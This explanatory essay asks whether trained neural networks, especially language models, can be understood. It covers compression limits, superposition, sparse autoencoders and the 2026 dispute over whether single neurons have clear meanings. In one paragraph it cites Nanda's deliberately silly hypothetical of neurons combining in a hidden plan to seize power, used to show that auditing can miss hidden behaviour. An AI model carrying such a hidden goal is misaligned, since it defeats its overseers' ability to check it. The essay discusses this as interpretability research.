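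Lillicrap and Kording suggest that, if trained networks can't be understood, people might look for ways to prove it. One way would be to prove that a network's weights have no short description, but a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin limits such proofs. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. In any given formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity is above a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues put this limit at often no more than a few thousand bits, and a language model's weights are far larger than that. If running time is capped, someone could in principle test every shorter program, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit. In practice, the evidence has to come from attempts to compress real networks.

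### How far trained networks compress

The 112 billion bits of a model with 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, about as much as the plain text of 23,000 books, assuming 0.6 megabytes per book.

Engineers shrink models in several ways. Pruning removes weights that matter little, quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this practice into a measurement. They fix a tolerated increase in a model's error and ask how hard they can compress the model before it exceeds the tolerance. The theory behind this starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights work almost equally well. If one setting in every 1,024 is good enough, ten bits suffice to pick out a good one. In general the cost is

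$$\log_2 \frac{\text{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)}, \qquad V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\text{Vol}(W)$ is the volume of all possible settings and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of those within the tolerance (leaving out a smaller logarithmic factor). Each time somebody halves the tolerance, they need about $\lambda$ more bits. In a model with no redundancy, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, and redundancy lowers it.

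Urdshals and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved during training. Models with a larger estimated $\lambda$ were generally harder to compress, and for quantisation the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large language model, so this agreement is mainly evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the models.

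Other researchers have measured how much a network can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes training hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, and finding that those trained on random data stop absorbing more at about 3.6 bits per weight. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels, though in tiny networks, the smallest of which stored only about 4,900 bits. For a model with 7 billion weights, these figures would mean:

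| Bits per weight | Source of the figure | Size | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | weights as stored | 14 GB | 23,000 |
| 3.6 | *How much do language models memorize?* | 3.2 GB | 5,300 |
| 2 | earlier estimate cited by Li | 1.8 GB | 2,900 |
| 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.7 GB | 1,200 |

These are storage limits under particular conditions, and nobody has measured the shortest description of an entire language model. As a rough guide, they suggest that between 75 and 95 per cent of the stored bits are redundant. A reader finishing one book a week would still need more than 20 years to read the shortest version. Lillicrap and Kording seem to be right about the length of a high-fidelity description of a whole language model.

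Lillicrap and Kording's example of image recognition supports their argument less well. In 2019 they reported that researchers had compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 parameters, and could not readily go lower. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 200 kilobytes, or a third of a book. Yet they insist that nobody could understand the compressed network either, and they are surely right. They say the same of much smaller networks that read handwritten digits. Something other than length must therefore be stopping people from understanding these networks. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a network with 1,000 weights whose equivalent program needs 10,000 lines of code. They argue that people would still understand the code better, because they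 can follow how each level of a program produces the next.

Li argues that skills can be compressed into fewer weights over time but facts can't. According to a trend that other researchers call the Densing Law, ability per weight doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-weight model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-weight model of 2023 on standard tests. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could deduce, such as the year an obscure institution opened. Storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, even if it must lie within a 500-year span. Across 93 openly available models, accuracy on these questions rose with size, but newer models showed no clear advantage. The monthly gain was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the Densing Law would imply 0.0129.

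Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filter must have strengthened the link with size, but it is harder to see how it would hide an improvement over time, so the result gives some support to Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons.

But incompressible facts needn't prevent understanding. Nobody can compress a telephone directory very far, yet anyone who knows that it lists names alphabetically understands how it works. Li cites research suggesting that some layers of a language model act as a memory that matches keys to stored values. If so, an explanation could describe how the model looks up a fact and leave the facts themselves to an appendix. Lillicrap and Kording also separate principles from data, but they count everything the network has learned as data. This seems hasty, because a network may learn procedures as well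 as facts. It is less clear whether anyone could separate procedures from facts in a network that recognises cats, because nobody knows what its appendix would contain.

### When a coarse description is both short and true

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why complicated systems often have simple descriptions. He argued that many of them are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts within a group affect each other strongly, while the groups affect each other weakly. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room soon even out, so someone studying how heat moves between rooms can give each room a single temperature and ignore the cubicles.

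A system can take much less to describe if its parts form groups. A thousand parts that all affect each other have 499,500 pairs to describe. If they form 100 groups of ten, and each group affects the others only through its overall state, there are 4,500 pairs of parts within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, or 9,450 in all.

Herbert Simon also had a reason to expect this structure in nature. He described two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the first is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. The second builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses very little work. Simon thought evolution favours systems built like the second maker's watches. This argument doesn't apply very well to trained networks. Engineers can resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and training usually adjusts all the weights together, so any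 part can come to rely on any other.

Limited storage may, however, lead models to learn general procedures. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that models memorise individual examples until they reach their storage capacity, and that as the data grow beyond this point they memorise less and generalise more. In at least one case, modular addition, researchers have written down the procedure a model learned.

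Lillicrap and Kording consider a different source of simple descriptions, the physics of gases. A few variables such as temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Cells in a brain may each be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth, so Lillicrap and Kording expect the analogy to mislead neuroscientists. They are probably right about the analogy, but a system can be nearly decomposable without having interchangeable parts. Mechanics can explain a car engine, for example, even though its parts are different from one another.

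The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) deals with the errors that a coarse description makes. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of the data, which may have exceptions, is more efficient than copying them out bit by bit, whether or not anybody has found that description. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, tolerate different amounts of error, and both predict well enough to make money from bets. By this standard, given enough comparisons, the digit-counting rule would describe a real pattern in the model's choices even if it got 7 per cent of them wrong, but that wouldn't show that any part of the model counts digits.

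Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Small shapes called gliders crawl across the grid, and someone who knows about gliders and what happens when they collide can predict much of what follows without updating every cell. These predictions are riskier but far quicker. Finzi and colleagues use the same example, but point out that a catalogue of shapes, speeds and collisions is longer than the rule of the game. The catalogue is useful only because the observer can't do all the computation needed to run the rule.

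Rule 54 gave a similar result. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others worked through the intermediate rows. The direct models did better with little computing power, and their descriptions grew longer as they got more. Past a certain threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, with a much shorter description, probably because they had learned the rule. Unlike the Game of Life, a trained network has a long exact description, at 14 gigabytes, so a coarse account of it could be both shorter and quicker to use.

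How much shorter a description can be than the system itself depends on how much of the system's behaviour it covers. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result about RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights. Researchers adapted it to a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers, and achieved 90 per cent of the performance that they got by adjusting all the weights. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 400 bytes. They mean nothing without the original model, so the relevant measure is the conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$. The result doesn't show whether people could understand the 200 numbers, but it does show that a change in behaviour can have a tiny description even when the whole system has an enormous one. An explanation of one behaviour might likewise be short for someone who takes the rest of the model as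 given. Lillicrap and Kording argue that no compact model of the brain's computation could work in a complicated environment. That may well be true of a model that has to do everything, but it is a much weaker objection to an account of a single behaviour.

### Explaining a network by how it learned

Herbert Simon also distinguished between describing a thing and describing how to make it. A circle is the set of points at an equal distance from a centre, or it is what you get by fixing one arm of a compass and turning the other. Lillicrap and Kording in effect advise giving up on the first kind of description for trained systems and looking for the second. In a workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni had similarly argued that researchers may get further by concentrating on architectures and algorithms than by asking what information a network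 contains.

The recipe for a brain is longer than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit on the information in human DNA at 6 billion bits, or about 1,250 books. They add that much of it is redundant or doesn't code for proteins, and that most of the roughly 20,000 genes surely carry no information specific to brains. The part relevant to brains may be far smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

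In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for explaining artificial networks by recipe. They predict a "learning mechanics" that would explain training as mechanics explains the motion of bodies, and they list results that already look like parts of it.

Some of these results are exact. If engineers leave out the fixed function $f$ from every neuron, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, and under suitable starting conditions researchers can solve the equations of learning. In the solution, the network learns the strongest relationships between input and output first and weaker ones later. Other results describe networks as their layers become infinitely wide and the behaviour of individual neurons averages out. Thanks to this work, engineers can now tune the learning rate, which sets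 the size of each training step, on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

Another result concerns how steeply the error curves around the current weights. Near the bottom of a valley with error $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to

$$x - \eta h x = (1 - \eta h)\,x$$

If the curvature $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than it started. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. When researchers trained ordinary networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now explain why it stops rising, but can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

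They openly acknowledge a bigger gap, which is that nobody can reliably predict from the data and architecture alone how fast a model's average error will fall as engineers add data, computing power or weights. The error follows a smooth curve, a power law, whose exponent sets how fast it falls. They hope for a way to predict the exponent within the next decade. They reject the argument that decades of failure show there is no theory to find, because researchers have had successful large networks to experiment on for only a short time. This seems fair, and the regularities they describe are good evidence that people can understand much about training.

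Such a theory may not explain why a model ranks 7.125 as larger than 7.3, because its laws mostly describe averages. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the error on that token goes up by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, but the average over a million tokens goes up by only 0.0000022. Two models could therefore follow the same power law as closely as anyone can measure and still give different answers about which decimal is larger. Theories of gases have the same limitation, but physicists rarely need to know what one molecule is doing, whereas users of a language model care about particular answers.

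The recipe does let us ask some what-if questions, such as whether the mistake would disappear if the training text contained no software version numbers. At present the most direct way to find out is to train the model again, which requires the same long computation that makes the weights deep. Ierusalem and Senin object to explanation by recipe on similar grounds. They argue that engineers often can't trace how a mistake in a network's architecture affects everything else, as programmers can with a mistake in ordinary code.

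Simon and colleagues discuss a finding that could help connect laws of training to a network's individual outputs. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, which suggests that the data sometimes determine particular outputs as well as averages. However, how similar two networks look internally depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

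The other is a method for tracing an answer back to training examples. For small changes in the weights $\theta$, a training step on an example $x'$ moves the output for another input $x$ by an amount proportional to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. If a handful of pages about software releases turned out to account for most of the mistake with decimals, that would be a short and useful explanation of where it came from. If a million pages each contributed a little, the heavy tail would be back. In neither case would anyone have learned what the model does with the digits when it reads the question. Simon and colleagues accept that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they look to interpretability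 researchers for those answers.

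## Whether the neurons of an artificial network have meanings people can name

One way to find out what a model does with the digits in a question is to work out what each of its neurons responds to. If one neuron responded to digits after a decimal point and another to version numbers, researchers would have the start of a parts list, the first thing they need for a mechanistic explanation. In early studies of image-recognition networks, many neurons matched things people have words for, which made this approach look promising. Then researchers found a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, that didn't seem to match anything.

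The usual procedure is to show the network a huge number of pictures and collect the ones that excite a neuron most. For the neuron with the label 4e:55 these were cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to the description that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeats from the original paper. That paper was *Zoom In* (2020), and its authors included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. (Nerve cells can respond to mixtures too, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.)

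Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so someone who learns that it is active still can't tell which the picture shows. One neuron like this would matter little, but if most are like this, a list of what each neuron responds to is nearly useless.

### Five features in two neurons

Much of the field came to accept an explanation called superposition, which Astral Codex Ten traces to the paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under this explanation, a network often has to represent more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. If each feature had its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features, which is few for a network that has to distinguish breeds of dog.

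The smallest interesting case has two neurons and five features, say cat, car, teapot, lemon and bridge. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The network can give each feature a direction in this plane, so that the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon:

$$v_k = (\cos 72^\circ k,\ \sin 72^\circ k), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

A later step measures whether a feature is present by multiplying the activations by the coordinates of that feature's direction and adding up the results. If only the cat is present, the reading for "cat" is 1. The readings for its two neighbours, "car" and "bridge", are $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$, and those for the other two features are $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to 0 leaves "cat" at 0.69 and the others at 0. Larger weights bring the 0.69 back up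 to 1.

Both neurons are now polysemantic. The one on the horizontal axis has an activation of 1 for a cat and 0.31 for a car or a bridge, although these three have nothing in common except their places on the pentagon.

Errors start when two features occur together. The network correctly reads a cat and a car, whose directions are neighbours. But the directions for "cat" and "teapot", which are not neighbours, add up to a short arrow that points exactly at "car". After the subtraction, the reading for "car" is 0.31 and the readings for "cat" and "teapot" are both zero, so the network misses both things in the picture and reports one that isn't there.

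Sharing neurons is tolerable when features are rare. Suppose each of the five features occurs in one picture in 100, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about one picture in 1,000, and about half of these coincidences cause a mistake. A network that gave its two neurons to "cat" and "car" and ignored the other three features would miss something in about 30 pictures in 1,000. But if each feature occurred in half of all pictures, two or more would occur together 81 per cent of the time, and sharing would not work.

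A layer in a large network could in principle hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. These small overlaps still add up if many features are active at once.

If networks do this, we shouldn't expect single neurons to make sense. A network could arrange the five features around the pentagon in many equally good ways, so we learn almost nothing about cats, cars or the network from finding that cats and cars share a neuron.

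### Undoing the mixture with a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the sharing. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$, $b_d$ to minimise

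$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the long list, so for any given input most of its entries end up at zero. The researchers choose the number $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active entries. In the pentagon example, most of the points that aren't at the centre lie on five rays, one for each feature, and an autoencoder with five entries can keep both penalties low by giving each ray an entry. The researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, people or another language model read the texts that activate each entry and name it.

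This worked well in 2023, when Anthropic tried it on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Human raters had scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning they couldn't form any hypothesis about it, but the dictionary contained entries that were easy to name, including one that seemed to stand for God. Companies soon built products on the method. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability startup, used it to let people inspect and adjust a version of Llama 3.

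Much of the enthusiasm had faded by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* lists what went wrong. Different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model. The entry for God responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well as the dictionaries.

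As a control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues in 2025 trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. These models had learned nothing, yet their features scored about as high on automated tests of interpretability as features from trained models. A likely reason is that the text already contains a lot of structure. For example, the word "Tuesday" enters the model as its own vector, random layers scramble this vector without destroying it, and the autoencoder can still find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". Being able to name a feature or a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it or uses it.

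Some researchers concluded that ordinary networks were too tangled to be a good starting point. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, in the hope that these models would be easier to understand.

### A neuron for pointed shapes

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and his colleagues had misread the original evidence. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Cammarata looked again at the pictures for 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, and for once asked what single thing the neuron might be responding to. Within seconds he thought it was obvious that the neuron was responding to a V, which cat faces and the fronts of cars both contain.

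This reading also makes predictions about pictures unrelated to cats or cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames excite it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The pool tables and the dobermann are better evidence than the original grid, because people who look for a common thread in a fixed set of pictures will usually find one. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V is what they share. It would be good to know whether a cat's V excites the neuron much more than a plain V drawn on paper, because if it does, "V shape" is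 only part of the right description.

*Zoom In* also presented a case of superposition, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread over a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He says it was the only such circuit (connected parts that carry out one computation) he ever saw, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

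His other evidence comes from retraining. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted, keeping its size and training data the same, and now counts 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones learned coarser categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

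This seems to be a problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1, though the essay is, by its own description, an informal working hypothesis, and the judgments of what counts as interpretable are largely Cammarata's own. An earlier experiment also suggests some caution about architectures meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Anthropic replaced the function inside each neuron with one called SoLU, and human evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from rated the new neurons as easier to interpret. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* sets out the hypothesis that the change created two tiers of features. Features that line up with single neurons would dominate the activations, while others would survive as faint patterns across many neurons until a later step rescaled the activations and made these patterns strong again. People who examined one neuron at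 a time would then see only the first tier.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one thing and, as training goes on, comes to respond to related things too. He describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another language model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

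Superposition and recursive generalization both imply that a neuron may respond to a long list of things that look unrelated. They differ over whether each item on the list has a sensible link to another. But a chain of sensible links can lead anywhere, just as three changes of one letter turn "cat" into "dog" by way of "cot" and "dot". Someone who knew only that a neuron had started with "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself", so by de Regt's standard of whether people can foresee what follows, the link adds less understanding than it seems to. One possible control would be to show raters pairs of items, half from the same neuron and half from different ones, and ask which pairs are related. If they found links almost as often in the pairs from different neurons, the links would mean very little.

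### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

The figures that drew most attention concern language models. Besides attention blocks, these models have layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, and in most recent models each neuron calculates

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor works like a gate. When it is near zero, the neuron does almost nothing. Otherwise, the second factor can make the activation positive or negative. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron as having a positive pole and a negative one.

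In Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The fifty-fold difference between these numbers does not show that interpretability improved that much in three years. thezvi warns that they are not like for like, and the two measurements differ in almost every way. The 2023 project examined GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. It had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and use it to predict the neuron's activation token by token, then scored how well the predictions matched the actual activations. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole has one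 main job, which is a more lenient test because a neuron can have one job that a short description captures poorly.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes the later figure look better. A neuron with one function when it is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative counts as two interpretable poles, though people in 2023 would have called it polysemantic.

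The closest thing to a fair comparison concerns GPT-2 XL itself. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The 2023 score was far lower, but the model's weights haven't changed since 2019, so that score must have reflected the tools and the criterion much more than the network. Nobody has said how much of the improvement comes from the tools and how much from the criterion.

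Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one calls a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He regards the percentage as a rough guide, which he included because early readers felt lost without a number. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. His objection seems right about the 90 per cent figure, which changes with the definition and so can't settle whether the neurons have single meanings. The figure could still be useful for comparing two models that the same people had rated by the same rules.

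### Predicting a neuron from its description

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such judgments with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2.0, for example, it would have risen by 0.058. That could happen if the right token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in one case in 38 and stayed the same in the others, or if every prediction became very slightly worse. The average can't distinguish between these, but it does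 show that weak activations contribute little in total, which supports Cammarata's habit of looking mostly at strong ones.

The other tests concern descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron. In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and a passage of text and predicts whether the neuron will fire. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the non-firing passages were random text, but random text makes the test easy. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado, and a judge given the much vaguer description "American places" would probably score almost as well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The Colorado neuron also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", which may be a coincidence, so whether the two count as related depends on how strict the reader is.

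The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers remove a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replace its strong activations with values that a simulator works out from the description alone. They report that this recovers 73 per cent of the damage, as a proportion of the most that anyone could have restored:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

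where $L$ is the loss with the neuron off, with the simulated values, and with the best restoration possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 2.00 when the neuron is intact, 2.10 when it is off and 2.02 at best. A simulator that brings the loss down to 2.042 then scores 73 per cent, although it has undone only 58 per cent of the whole damage. Even so, this is the most informative number in the paper, because a description can't score well on it just by sounding plausible. It has to say when the neuron fires and how strongly, and the model's own predictions improve only if the simulated values are close enough.

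Finally, they used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a small version of the intervention test. If the description of the Colorado neuron had fit the examples only by chance, there would be no reason to expect a new passage based on it to make the neuron fire more strongly than anything in the collection.

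Cammarata and the paper's four other authors work at Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits from a finding that people can read networks directly. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Goodfire had also built products on the sparse autoencoders that the new work would partly replace. Its commercial interest is still a good reason to want measurements by people who work elsewhere, and two sets appeared within three weeks.

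### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, who did the study in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, look at what a neuron contributes once it has fired. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, which is the vector that the model carries along for each token.

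One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it is as polysemantic as any neuron in InceptionV1. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". The automatic description of this neuron by Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John, because it covers only what activates the neuron. Some of the confusion about neurons may therefore come from studying what activates them but not how they affect the output.

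Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that a neuron that fires for a cat doesn't also push the model towards cars. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning in the everyday sense, since the same neuron can fire for things as different as a hacker's tool and an apostle. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

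Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a language model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons, which all write into a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. That is 112 neurons for each dimension, so their outputs can't all be perpendicular and some must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One of her arguments is that if features overlapped everywhere, the interference would produce too much noise. Another is that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts has found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more parts than neurons if the neurons shared a larger number of features. This view would reconcile the toy model with the tidy neurons, but Linsefors presents it as her current belief,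 and the evidence for it is still thin.

### How many neurons a person would have to read

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The post fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and asks how many neurons a model must keep for each token to stay within it. As models get larger, the *share* that they need falls, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed goes up:

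| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise may come from how it was measured. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller allowance, but this could hardly account for a factor of 20.

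The number of neurons matters more than the share for what a person can grasp. If each neuron had a perfect 60-character description, the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would fill about 29 books.

inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. The original test had left one expert untouched, the one that handles every token. Once that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8, and if one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12 per cent. The post raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models in general. In two of them, neurons looked very selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, much as a clerk who receives only letters about pensions will seem to be a specialist. Goodfire's model routes tokens differently, and nobody has done this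 check on it. All these counts come from a single group, but anyone with the models could repeat them. The same people plan to test the 90 per cent figure next.

Several critics think the dispute over single neurons misses what makes networks hard to understand. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and worries that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

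Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the November measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may be compatible despite seeming far apart, because naming a neuron does not explain what the model does with it. Someone trying to learn why Olmo 3 got an answer wrong might find the neuron that responds to digits after a decimal point. They would still need to find out whether a later step counts those digits or compares their values.

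Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a more specific worry about completeness. Even if people can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to seize power when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. The 2 to 4 per cent that nobody understands come to between about 65,000 and 130,000, and the possible pairs among all the poles run into the trillions. Anyone who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour has to address these pairs, which a list of names for single neurons doesn't do.

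Combinations of neurons can also carry meaning in ordinary cases. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the space of a model's activations. A neuron whose axis pointed at Sunday on such a circle would respond to Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and a rater might reasonably name it "around the weekend". The name would be correct, but it would leave out the circle, which could let a model work out what day comes three days after Friday by turning through a fixed angle. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

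Explaining one answer may take far fewer than 286,000 neurons, since most of those serve to keep predictions accurate across every kind of text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that matter to a particular task, and found that describing those parts takes about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder entries. This suggests that researchers can start from the model's own neurons to trace a single behaviour, without a second network that might add structure of its own.

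## Whether the computations of an artificial network can be written as algorithms

Once researchers have traced a behaviour to certain neurons, they still have to explain step by step what the network does with them, as a textbook explains long division. They have come closest with a tiny network that only does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one attention block and one layer of 512 neurons, with roughly 227,000 weights in total. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the training data contained 30 per cent of them.

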